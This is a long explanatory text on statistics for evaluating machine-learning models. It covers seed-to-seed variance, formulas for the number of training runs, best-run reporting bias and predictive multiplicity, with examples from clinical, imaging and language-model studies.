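An ordinary confidence interval over test patients would be about ±0.008 in every row, because the calculation resamples patients but keeps the trained models fixed. With one run per checkpoint, the true margin is more than twice as wide. Even with unlimited test patients, it would be ±0.017. An analyst who has several runs can use the Multi-Bootstrap to account for variation across both patients and training runs.

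*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* shows how misleading the narrower interval can be. With the original seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 items cut the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9% to 3.9%. The 95% interval for the change was −2.0 to −0.1 points, which excludes zero. The improvement disappeared on retraining with three new seeds, which gave average error rates of 3.97% with the smaller training set and 4.03% with the larger one.

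### Three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model

The spread across seeds can be much larger than the differences researchers want to study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a project to make language models reason in Greek. The researchers built several training datasets and compared their effects on accuracy. They then retrained one model, a version of Qwen with 35 billion weights fine-tuned with LoRA, and changed only the seed.

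| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format | Greek share of reasoning | Median length of reasoning (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 1.00 | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 1.00 | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 1.00 | 152 |

The average scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7 points. The usual error bar for a 1,000-question test was ±3.4 points, and the researchers estimate that variation between runs was about twice that. Five conclusions they had already written down no longer held.

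The language of the reasoning did not vary between runs, so a behaviour can be steadier than accuracy. However, its share of 1.00 is the maximum, which leaves little room for variation. The length of the reasoning has no such limit. It varied by 20 words between runs with different seeds, which is no steadier than accuracy in relative terms, but fine-tuning had cut it from about 1,000 words to about 150. That reduction is more than 40 times the range between runs, so a single run would have been enough to detect it.

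Other behaviours vary more between runs. In the same three runs, the share of answers in the wrong format ranged from 3% to 41%. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the comparison of methods for training detectors of unsafe prompts, also measured how often the detectors flagged harmless prompts. The standard deviation of this rate across seeds reached 13 to 18 points, compared with about 1.5 points for accuracy on ordinary test prompts. A team therefore has to estimate the spread separately for each behaviour it cares about.

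### A formula for the number of runs

Once a team has an estimate of the spread, a standard formula gives the number of runs:

*n* ≥ 2 [(1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the difference to detect and *n* is the number of runs per arm (an arm is one of the procedures under comparison). The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ.

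The largest effect in the Greek project was 6.3 points. With σ = 4.4, the formula gives 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/6.3)² = 10.2, or 11 runs per arm. A difference of 3.2 points requires 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/3.2)² = 39.7, or 40 runs per arm. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The researchers didn't have the resources for either number, but they established one effect of 6.9 points by comparing two groups among 15 separately trained models. Models that differ in other respects can therefore serve as repetitions if each group contains enough of them.

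Since 2 × 3.24² is about 21, the formula shortens to *n* ≈ 21(σ/Δ)².

| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 84 |

These numbers apply when the standard deviation is known and the scores are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is estimated from the same runs, each arm needs about one more run. The formula also doesn't account for random variation in which patients are in the test set.

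Many published comparisons use one training run per condition. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a 2021 simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues in which such comparisons showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real improvements.

A team with a fixed budget can turn the formula round and calculate the smallest difference it could detect. For an 80% chance of detection, this is

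(1.96 + 0.84) σ √(2/*n*).

With 15 runs per arm, the smallest detectable difference is almost exactly one standard deviation. The detectors of unsafe prompts had about that many runs, enough to reveal a 1.5-point difference in accuracy but not a 10-point difference in how often two detectors flag harmless prompts.

Showing that two procedures are equally good requires a different test, because a non-significant difference may only mean that there were too few runs. The usual approach is to fix a margin in advance and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used a margin of ±2 points to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, with 15 runs each. Full fine-tuning was ahead by 2.06 points, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95, so the equivalence test was inconclusive. With both learning rates tuned, the interval ran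 from −0.75 to 0.00 and the methods counted as equivalent. Tuning also cut the standard deviation for LoRA from 1.99 to 0.65 points. By the formula, a spread three times smaller reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about nine, so finding a stable recipe can save far more computation than the search uses.

### How well a few runs measure the spread

σ is the hardest number to estimate. The table gives the 95% interval for its true value as multiples of the measured value, assuming that scores are normally distributed.

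| Number of runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |

The true standard deviation for the three Greek runs could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 28 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take 3 runs per arm at the lower limit and about 400 at the upper limit. The upper limit is hardly plausible for scores in the seventies, but the figures of 11 and 40 runs are clearly rough. It is also doubtful that the scores are normally distributed, because two runs scored about 76 and one scored 68.7, which looks more like an occasional failure than even scatter. Three runs are too few to show how often such failures happen.

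A small sample can also make the spread look too small, which creates false significance. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) tested a faster way to apply LoRA to models with weights compressed to 4 bits. One variant beat its baseline by 0.29 points over three seeds, with p = 0.005 and no overlap between the two sets of runs. After three more seeds for each, the lead was similar, at 0.32 points, but the p-value was 0.14 because the standard deviations had grown from about 0.06 to about 0.35. This nearly sixfold increase is within the table's interval for three runs. Islam points out that there was no sign of the problem in the three-seed results.

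Single runs were even less reliable in the same project. On another model, Islam's method beat the baseline by 1.1 points with one seed but by only 0.3 points over three seeds, because the baseline happened to score lowest on the first seed.

### Runs that share a seed

Fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable. Islam trained one configuration three times with the same seed and got a standard deviation of 0.24 points, compared with 0.25 across six runs with different seeds. Islam did not use deterministic software, so rounding differences were enough to make the runs differ.

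The data suggest that changing the seed adds little to the spread that nondeterministic software already produces. This is weaker than Islam's conclusion that the seed controls almost none of the variation. The experiments on small pre-trained models suggested that one source of chance can produce most of the spread by itself, so with fully deterministic software, different seeds might produce the same spread of about 0.25 points. The estimate from three same-seed runs is also rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 1.5 points.

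Other systems give much more consistent results when a seed is reused. In the comparison of two model designs described earlier, repeating a run with the same seed changed the result very little. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that one model, retrained with its original seed, gave exactly the same probabilities for every test prompt, but the paper does not guarantee this for other runs. A team can check its own system by repeating one seed two or three times. If those runs differ as much as runs with different seeds, giving both arms the same seeds will not cancel any variation, and the comparison needs the full number of runs.

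### Evidence from clinical models

The spread in clinical language tasks is often smaller than in these examples. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise when a radiology report rules out a finding, as in "no evidence of dissection". They fine-tuned three BERT-type checkpoints with many combinations of training size and label source, for a total of 420 configurations, and ran each configuration with three seeds. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1.

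| Training reports | Configurations | Median standard deviation in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 to 840 | 300 | 0.015 |
| 1,260 to 4,200 | 120 | 0.006 |
| All sizes | 420 | 0.012 |

The configuration that varied most between runs had a standard deviation of 0.077. It used only 252 reports, labelled by another language model instead of a doctor. One run of such a model could easily mislead a team with little data, but a team with thousands of expert-labelled reports is less likely to be misled.

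The seeds in this study also selected the training reports, so the figures for all but the full training set include random variation from both training and data selection. These figures probably overstate the random variation from training alone. But a standard deviation calculated from three runs is more often too low than too high. If scores are normally distributed, a median estimate of 0.012 corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 0.014.

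Even a small spread between runs matters when the checkpoints' scores are close. With the full training set and expert labels, the best F1 scores of the three checkpoints were 0.985, 0.984 and 0.982. If the standard deviation is 0.006, detecting the largest of these differences, 0.003, takes 84 runs per checkpoint. Weng and colleagues had three, and they sensibly describe the checkpoints as comparable.

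Their confidence intervals come from resampling test reports. Models trained on expert labels beat GPT-5.3 Chat by 0.009, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.017. The researchers gave GPT-5.3 Chat ten example reports in its prompt and tried three sets of examples. Across the chatbots they tested, the standard deviation from the choice of examples was 0.006 to 0.008, so an average over three sets has a standard error of about 0.004. Including this error would reduce the gap from about 2.1 standard errors to about 1.5, so it would no longer be significant.

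An earlier clinical study found no significant difference between runs. In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) tested three clinical language models on four tasks after adding noise such as misspellings and missing words to the text. They fine-tuned each model four times and used paired t-tests to compare the first run's scores with those of each other run. The p-values were all between 0.54 and 0.56.

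A high p-value from a paired t-test is weak evidence that the runs were alike, because the test checks only whether one set of scores is higher on average. If a second run did better on misspellings and worse on missing words, the changes could cancel out and the p-value would be high. Moradi and colleagues did not publish the scores of the extra runs or their standard deviation, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the test could have missed. With four runs per model, it could have been considerable.

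### How much of the spread is luck with the test cases

Scores can vary between runs even if every run produces an equally good model. Changing the seed can move borderline cases across the decision threshold. A run that happens to get more of the test set's borderline cases right scores higher, but it has no advantage on new patients. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that this chance variation accounts for most of the spread in standard training.

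Jordan trained a small image-recognition network 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their high scores were mostly luck.

The errors also behaved almost like independent coin flips. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results are independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get case *i* wrong. With independent errors, the variance of the error rate on a test set of *n* cases is

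(1/*n*²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the fully trained networks, and Jordan measured 0.149. Any variance beyond the prediction indicates real differences in quality between runs. (For an unbiased estimate, Jordan multiplies the excess by *n*/(*n* − 1), which hardly matters for a large test set.)

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points. The middle column for BERT comes from subtracting the variances.

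| Model | Spread on the test set | Luck with the test cases | Real spread in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, 4 passes through the data | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Image network, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 2.24 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

The luck component is similar for the two BERT models, which shared a test set. The real spread is ten times larger for the 24-layer model, whose fine-tuning often failed in experiments by Mosbach and colleagues.

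A team can estimate the luck component without thousands of runs. On a yes-or-no task, two runs disagree on case *i* with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), so the variance formula reduces to *D*/(2*n*), where *D* is the share of cases on which two runs disagree. If two runs disagree on 8% of 2,000 patients, luck alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.08/4,000), or 0.45 percentage points of accuracy. If the measured standard deviation is 0.6 points, the real spread is about √(0.6² − 0.45²) = 0.4 points.

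In HALDETECT, models that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 test items. By this calculation, luck could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.28 to 0.40 points. The measured standard deviations were 0.12 to 0.38, so the models may all have been equally good. An interval over test items already allows for this kind of luck. The apparent benefit of more data, which did not hold up on retraining, may therefore have been an ordinary false alarm. False alarms are fairly likely when researchers compare several training sizes and an interval only just excludes zero.

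Jordan's argument applies only to test cases from the same source as the training data. When Jordan trained 1,000 larger image networks, the real standard deviation between runs was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The language models of McCoy and colleagues show the same contrast. Their pairwise disagreement was 6.9% on 9,815 ordinary sentence pairs, which implies that luck contributes a standard deviation of up to 0.19 points. The range of their scores suggests a total standard deviation of about 0.24, so luck could explain over half of the variance on ordinary pairs, but not the far larger differences on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the training records should expect real differences between runs.

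The analysis is also limited to error rates, and two models with the same error rate can differ in calibration or in their predictions for individual patients.

### The bias from reporting the best run

Developers who train several models often report the best score. That score overstates what the training procedure usually achieves, and the bias grows with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best run is expected to exceed the average by the following amounts:

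| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.005 between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 0.008 above average, which is three times the gap between PubMedBERT and CORe on mortality prediction. A team that trains its own model ten times, reports the best run, and trains a competitor's model only once can therefore show a convincing lead even when the two procedures are equally good. Giving both the same number of runs helps, but comparing their best runs still favours the procedure whose scores vary more.

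Dodge and colleagues showed the size of the effect in 2020 by fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times. Their best model scored 77.3% at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 70.4% in earlier published work with the same BERT model. The validation set has only 277 examples, so the gain amounts to 19 examples. On a paraphrase task, their best BERT model scored above published results for newer models such as XLNet and RoBERTa. They changed only the seeds, although they also checked each model many times during training and kept its best result. The best score was still rising after hundreds of runs.

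The same bias affects current models. The HALDETECT team's official error rate was 3.5%, the lowest of ten submissions to the test. Three new runs of the same recipe averaged 4.07%. The official model was the best of 16, counting these runs and the other retrained models. It beat the average of the three new runs by 0.57 points, or about 1.8 standard deviations, which is almost exactly the lead expected for the best of 16 equally good models.

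Choosing the best run can still be worthwhile if the runs really differ. Jordan's figures for BERT give a rough estimate of the benefit, assuming that scores are normally distributed and the validation set is as informative as the test set. The best of ten runs of the 12-layer model would appear 1.2 points better than average, but its real advantage would be less than 0.1 points. The best of ten runs of the 24-layer model would appear 3.4 points better, with a real advantage of about 3.0 points. The 12-layer estimate is consistent with Jordan's own check, in which the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

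## Measuring how often equally accurate models disagree about a patient

Two models can make the same number of errors on different patients. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs does not show this, because accuracy depends only on the number of errors. An analyst who keeps every model's prediction for every test patient can count the patients on whom the models disagree. Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" for conflicting predictions from models with equal measured accuracy.

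### Four measures and ten patients

Suppose two models each give a yes-or-no prediction for the same patients. Agreement is the share of patients for whom the two predictions match. Correct agreement is the share for whom both predictions match the actual outcome.

agreement = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*f*(xᵢ) = *g*(xᵢ)]

correct agreement = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*f*(xᵢ) = *g*(xᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]

The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

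In 2020, Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced two measures for larger sets of models. Both compare a baseline model *f*₀, such as the one a hospital intends to use, with a set F of competing models that are about as accurate.

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*g*(xᵢ) ≠ *f*₀(xᵢ) for at least one *g* in F]

discrepancy = the largest value, over all *g* in F, of (1/*n*) Σ 1[*g*(xᵢ) ≠ *f*₀(xᵢ)]

Ambiguity is the share of patients whose prediction would change under at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the hospital replaced the baseline with a single competitor. In the invented example below, 1 means the patient died or the model predicted death.

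| Patient | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each model is right about eight patients. A and B disagree on patients 3 and 6, so their agreement is 80%. They are both right about seven patients, so their correct agreement is 70%. With A as the baseline, switching to either B or C changes two predictions, so the discrepancy is 20%. Ambiguity is 30%, because patients 2, 3 and 6 would each get a different prediction under B, C or both. All three models are wrong about patient 4, and no measure of disagreement can detect that.

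Adding models to the set can raise ambiguity but never lower it. If a run has a probability ε of misclassifying a patient, the chance that *M* independent runs are not unanimous is 1 − ε^*M* − (1 − ε)^*M*. For ε = 0.02, this is 4% with two runs and 64% with 50, so ambiguities from different numbers of runs are not comparable. Nobody can search all possible neural networks, so *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) approximates the two measures with a sample of 100 models. In a dataset about criminal reoffending, 38% of people could get conflicting predictions from models with nearly the same test loss. Such figures are lower limits because a sample can miss conflicts.

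A clinical model usually returns a risk, so a yes-or-no prediction depends on the chosen threshold. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) avoids the threshold by counting patients whose predicted risk differs between models by at least a set amount. Developers should correct calibration before counting, because otherwise a comparison of PubMedBERT with BioBERT would mostly measure the difference between their average predicted risks.

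Percent agreement can be misleadingly high when the outcome is rare. Suppose two models each flag 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 patients are flagged by both. The models disagree on 100 patients, so their agreement is 90%, even though each model does not flag half the patients the other flags. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.44.

### How far two models can disagree

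When two yes-or-no predictions conflict, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of conflicts, *D*, therefore cannot exceed the two error rates added together. If both models have an error rate of *e*, then

*D* ≤ 2*e*.

Two models with 60% accuracy (*e* = 0.4) could disagree on 80% of patients. This happens if each model is wrong about a different 40% of patients and both are right about the rest. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) uses this case as an illustration. It is an extreme, since models with independent errors would disagree on 48% of patients, and models with identical errors would disagree on none.

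The same reasoning links accuracy to agreement. Each conflict adds one correct prediction to the two models' combined total, and each correct agreement adds two. Dividing by two gives

average accuracy = correct agreement + *D*/2.

In the ten-patient example, this is 70% + 10% = 80%. The equation holds for any two yes-or-no models, so readers can use it to check published results.

### Language models fine-tuned with ten seeds

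Bui and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and Llama-3.2-3B on 12 language tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. They trained all of RoBERTa's weights but used LoRA for Llama. They fine-tuned each model ten times per task, changing only the random seed, which gives 45 pairs of runs to compare for each model on each task.

They call their measure of spread "variance", but the formula has a square root, so it is a standard deviation in percentage points. The table shows some of their results.

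| Task | RoBERTa accuracy | Standard deviation | Agreement | Llama accuracy | Standard deviation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 95.6% | 0.6 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.3 | 98.3% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 92.0% | 0.1 | 95.6% | 89.4% | 0.1 | 96.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE, GLUE) | 85.0% | 1.5 | 91.1% | 85.9% | 3.3 | 88.8% |
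| The same task in SuperGLUE | 72.9% | 16.7 | 70.1% | 68.7% | 2.8 | 71.7% |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? (WiC) | 68.6% | 2.8 | 80.4% | 68.7% | 1.6 | 85.9% |
| Which of two causes or effects is likelier? (COPA) | 73.0% | 16.8 | 64.9% | 84.2% | 5.2 | 86.8% |

Agreement was at least 95% on the tasks with the most training data, except one, where RoBERTa's agreement was 75%. It was 65 to 72% on some tasks with little training data. However, RoBERTa's correlation between agreement and training set size was only 0.43 across 11 of the tasks, which could easily arise by chance with so few tasks.

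Ten of the tasks have two possible answers and use accuracy as their score, which gives 20 results to check with the equation above. Nineteen fit to within 0.1 percentage points. The exception is RoBERTa on the SuperGLUE version of RTE, where the published correct agreement is 64.6% but the accuracy and agreement imply 57.9%. The equation also reveals an error in the preprint by Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), which has the same title and covers five of the ten seeds. The preprint reports a correct agreement of 52.3% on a paraphrase task, which is impossible because an average accuracy of 90.3% requires at least 80.7%. The published version gives 86.8%.

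RoBERTa's low agreement on RTE probably comes from runs that failed to learn. If four runs scored about 53%, close to guessing, and six scored about 86%, the average would be 73% and the standard deviation 16 points, close to the published figures. A failed run that always gives the same answer agrees with a good run about half the time, which would lower average agreement to about 70%. The same thing may have happened on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. RoBERTa's agreement there fell from 94.8% in the preprint to 86.8% with ten seeds, and the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.2 to 7.4 points. One failed run among the new seeds would be enough to cause both changes, although the two versions may also have used different training settings.

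Failed runs explain only some of the low agreement. Llama's agreement on RTE in SuperGLUE was just as low, yet the standard deviation of its scores was only 2.8 points. On WiC, RoBERTa's scores had the same small spread, but two runs gave different answers to one question in five. Teams should report how many runs failed and calculate agreement among the rest. A developer can easily spot and discard a failed run, but cannot tell from the scores that two good runs disagree.

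### Fifteen hundred medical imaging models

The largest medical experiment on this question used images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four types of image network on five datasets, running each of the 20 combinations 50 times. They trained another 500 networks to study model size. All the networks started from weights pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Within each group of 50, the researchers varied only the starting values of the new output layer and kept the data order, software and processor the same.

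A case counts as unstable here if at least one of the 50 models gives a different diagnosis from the others. The share of unstable cases ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with a network called ConvNeXt to 50% for breast ultrasound with EfficientNetB2. This definition is strict, since even a 49-to-1 split makes a case unstable. Two randomly chosen ConvNeXt models disagreed on only 0.4% of the blood cell images, and two randomly chosen EfficientNetB2 models disagreed on 10.6% of the ultrasounds.

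| Images | Test cases | Average error | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 0.8 to 1.3% | 0.4 to 0.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 4.8 to 8.4% | 3.7 to 6.7% |
| Retinal scans | 1,000 | 8.6 to 14.0% | 4.1 to 6.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 500 | about 17% | 2.7 to 4.0% |
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 11.5 to 16.1% | 7.1 to 10.6% |

Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that two independently trained networks should disagree about as often as each is wrong, if a group of such networks is well calibrated. Their own data mostly do not fit this. On chest X-rays, the models disagreed about a fifth as often as they erred, so they must have shared most of their errors. One likely reason is that the runs shared nearly everything, including the pre-trained weights and the order of the images. Varying more sources of randomness might reveal more disagreement.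 The MultiBERTs, for example, agreed less often when the pre-training seed changed as well.

Validation accuracy was a poor predictor of test accuracy. Models near the top on the validation set often did badly on the test set, and the run used to tune the learning rate did not stand out on either. Sample size is part of the reason, since the ultrasound validation set has only 78 images and each one changes accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The retinal validation set is much larger, with 10,832 scans, but the best models' error rates were about 2% on it and 6 to 12% on the test set. The validation set is evidently easier, so a model's rank on it is of little use in predicting its rank on the test set.

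### Whether the models were equally good

The title of the imaging study describes its models as equally valid. To support this, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of the most accurate model in each group. They counted another model as different only if its interval did not overlap with the best model's. By this rule, just two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment differed from the best in their group.

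Failing to detect a difference between two models does not show that they are equally accurate, and this rule can miss large differences. On the 156 test ultrasounds, it would treat a ResNet50 model with 15 errors and one with 33 as indistinguishable. The rule also requires stronger evidence of a difference than its 95% label suggests. For two independent samples of similar size, the intervals separate only when the gap reaches about 2.8 times its standard error, which corresponds to a significance level of about 0.6% instead of 5%. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that the method is conservative.

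The models also classified the same images, so a paired test has more power. McNemar's test ignores the images on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the first model alone is right on *b* images and the second alone on *c*, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Suppose one model makes 64 errors on 1,000 retinal scans and another makes 90. Their confidence intervals overlap. But if *b* is 33 and *c* is 7, the statistic is 16.9, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

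The researchers also ran this test and reported the results in their methods section. In each group, they compared the first model, which had the tuned learning rate, with the other 49. If all the models were equally good, about 5% of the comparisons would be significant by chance.

| Images | Significantly different on validation set | Significantly different on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0 to 8% | 0 to 4% |
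| Abdominal CT | 0 to 39% | 10 to 65% |
| Retinal scans | 0 to 16% | 37 to 59% |
| Chest X-rays | 0 to 2% | 0 to 20% |
| Breast ultrasound | 0 to 16% | 0 to 25% |

Each range covers the four network types. The 49 comparisons in a group all involve the same model, so if that model is unusual, it could produce many significant results. On retinal scans, however, all four groups show the same pattern. When the researchers used the best model as the reference, even fewer models were indistinguishable from it (12% in one CT group). That comparison exaggerates the differences, because the best of 50 scores is partly due to luck.

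The models therefore did differ in quality on the retinal and CT test sets. The claim that they are equally valid is most plausible for blood cells, and the ultrasound test set is too small to decide. A more defensible claim is that developers could not have picked out the better retinal models in advance, because most looked the same as the first model on the validation scans. Similarly, Jordan's image networks were nearly equal in quality on ordinary photographs but differed more on sketches.

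A developer who cannot identify the better model still has to deploy one, so its prediction for a patient whose case is unstable depends on a random number. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Creel and Hellman argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. Lockfisch and colleagues think patients do have such rights, because they are promised consistent, evidence-based treatment and informed consent. They do not try to answer the legal question.

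### The effect of model size

A larger network can represent more complicated functions, so its runs might disagree more. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two versions of EfficientNet, with 5.3 and 19.5 million weights. The last column of the table gives the share of images that switched between stable and unstable.

| Images | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large | Change in share of stable cases (points) | Cases that changed status |
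|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 | 5.4% |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 | 14.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 | 5.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 | 30.8% |

Where the larger network was clearly more accurate, its runs also agreed on more cases. Elsewhere, the share of cases on which runs agreed hardly changed, but they disagreed about different patients. On chest X-rays, that share rose by 0.1 percentage points, while about one image in 20 switched between agreement and disagreement. A hospital that upgrades to a larger model therefore has to repeat the patient-level comparison.

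The researchers conclude that larger models disagree less only because they are more accurate. They tested only two sizes of one network on five datasets, which is limited evidence. In Jordan's experiments, the 24-layer BERT had a much larger real spread in quality than the 12-layer version, so the result may not hold for language models that are hard to fine-tune.

### Ensembles that abstain

Lockfisch and colleagues tested a rule for ensembles, which are groups of models used together. If all the models give the same diagnosis, the ensemble returns it. Otherwise, it abstains and a doctor decides. They tried ensembles of two, five and ten models.

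With two models, the share of deferred patients equals the disagreement rate, so it ranged from 0.4% to 10.6%. Larger ensembles defer more patients because each added model may disagree with the others. In the ultrasound group with the most conflicts, two models would defer 10.6% of cases and all 50 would defer 50%, so a ten-model ensemble would defer a share between those figures.

The equation above gives the gain in accuracy from using two models. Breast ultrasound is a two-class task, and the EfficientNetB2 models were right 88.5% of the time on average. Two of them agree on 89.4% of cases and are both right on 88.5 − 5.3 = 83.2%, so when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. Out of 156 patients, a single model would misdiagnose about 18. The pair would misdiagnose about 10 and pass the 17 cases where they disagree to a doctor. On average, each model alone would have been right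 on about half of those 17.

Ensembles also agreed with one another more often than single models did. The table gives the share of a predictor's decisions that a second predictor of the same size repeated.

| Images and network | Single models | Ten-model ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, ResNet50 | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Retinal scans, ConvNeXt | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| Breast ultrasound, GC ViT | 91.2% | 93.5% |
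| Breast ultrasound, ResNet50 | 90.0% | 87.9% |

These figures understate the benefit because cases on which the second ensemble abstained do not count as repeated. This may explain the fall in the last row, since abstentions are common in that dataset.

McCoy and colleagues counted how often 100 BERT models answered unanimously in a language task. Based on those counts, a rule that required all 100 to agree would defer at least 28% of the ordinary sentence pairs, compared with 6.9% for a rule that required two models to agree. With the 100-model rule, accuracy on the pairs that weren't deferred would be at least 92.5%, compared with about 84% without the rule.

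The imaging study compared ensembles that could abstain on difficult cases with single models that never abstained. A fairer comparison, which the study did not include, would have a single model defer the same number of patients, choosing those whose predicted probabilities are closest to the threshold. This would take almost no extra computation, so a useful next step is to test whether a model's own confidence identifies the predictions that would change with a new seed.

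### Estimating consistency from one model

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, looked for a way to find unstable predictions without retraining. They fine-tuned T0 and FLAN-T5 on tables by turning each row into sentences such as "The age is 54". The training sets had only 64, 128 or 512 examples. To measure how often predictions actually conflicted, they trained 40 models per setting with different seeds and treated models as equally accurate within a tolerance of two percentage points.

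With 512 examples of heart disease data, average accuracy was 82%. Two models disagreed on 5% of patients, and 18% of patients got conflicting predictions from at least two of the 40. With 64 examples, only 6% did, so more data did not reduce the conflicts here. (One published row, for diabetes with 128 examples, must contain an error. It gives a discrepancy of 17% but conflicts for only 13% of patients, and every case that counts towards discrepancy is also a conflict.)

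Their measure, called local stability, uses small random changes to the input. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, before processing it. The method adds noise to the embedding of one patient's row to get *k* nearby points, runs the model on each, and computes

S = (1/*k*) Σ *f*(xᵢ) − (1/*k*) Σ |*f*(x) − *f*(xᵢ)|,

where *f*(x) is the model's probability for the class it predicted. A prediction gets a high score if the model is confident across the whole neighbourhood and its probability barely moves.

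Suppose a model gives two patients a probability of 0.90. For the first, four nearby points give 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.90. Their average is 0.90 and their average change from the original 0.90 is 0.01, so S is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. For the second, the points give 0.90, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.45. Their average is 0.70 and their average change is 0.225, so S is 0.475. Although the model is equally confident about both patients, a slightly different model is more likely to change the prediction for the second.

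Hamman and colleagues used one model to calculate each case's local stability, with *k* = 30, and compared it with how often pairs of the 40 models disagreed about that case. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation for models trained on 128 examples.

| Dataset | Confidence alone | Randomly removing weights | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Heart disease | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
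| Income (Adult) | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| German credit | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Confidence identified consistent predictions nearly as well as local stability did for diabetes but much less well for heart disease, so a team can't assume that confident predictions are consistent. Using local stability also saved time on the income data, where training one model and calculating its stability scores took 24 minutes, compared with 551 minutes to train and evaluate 100 models.

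The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it is too weak to use at this sample size. Under certain assumptions, the probability that the average prediction of all the fine-tuned models is at least S − ε is no less than

1 − exp(−*k*ε²/32).

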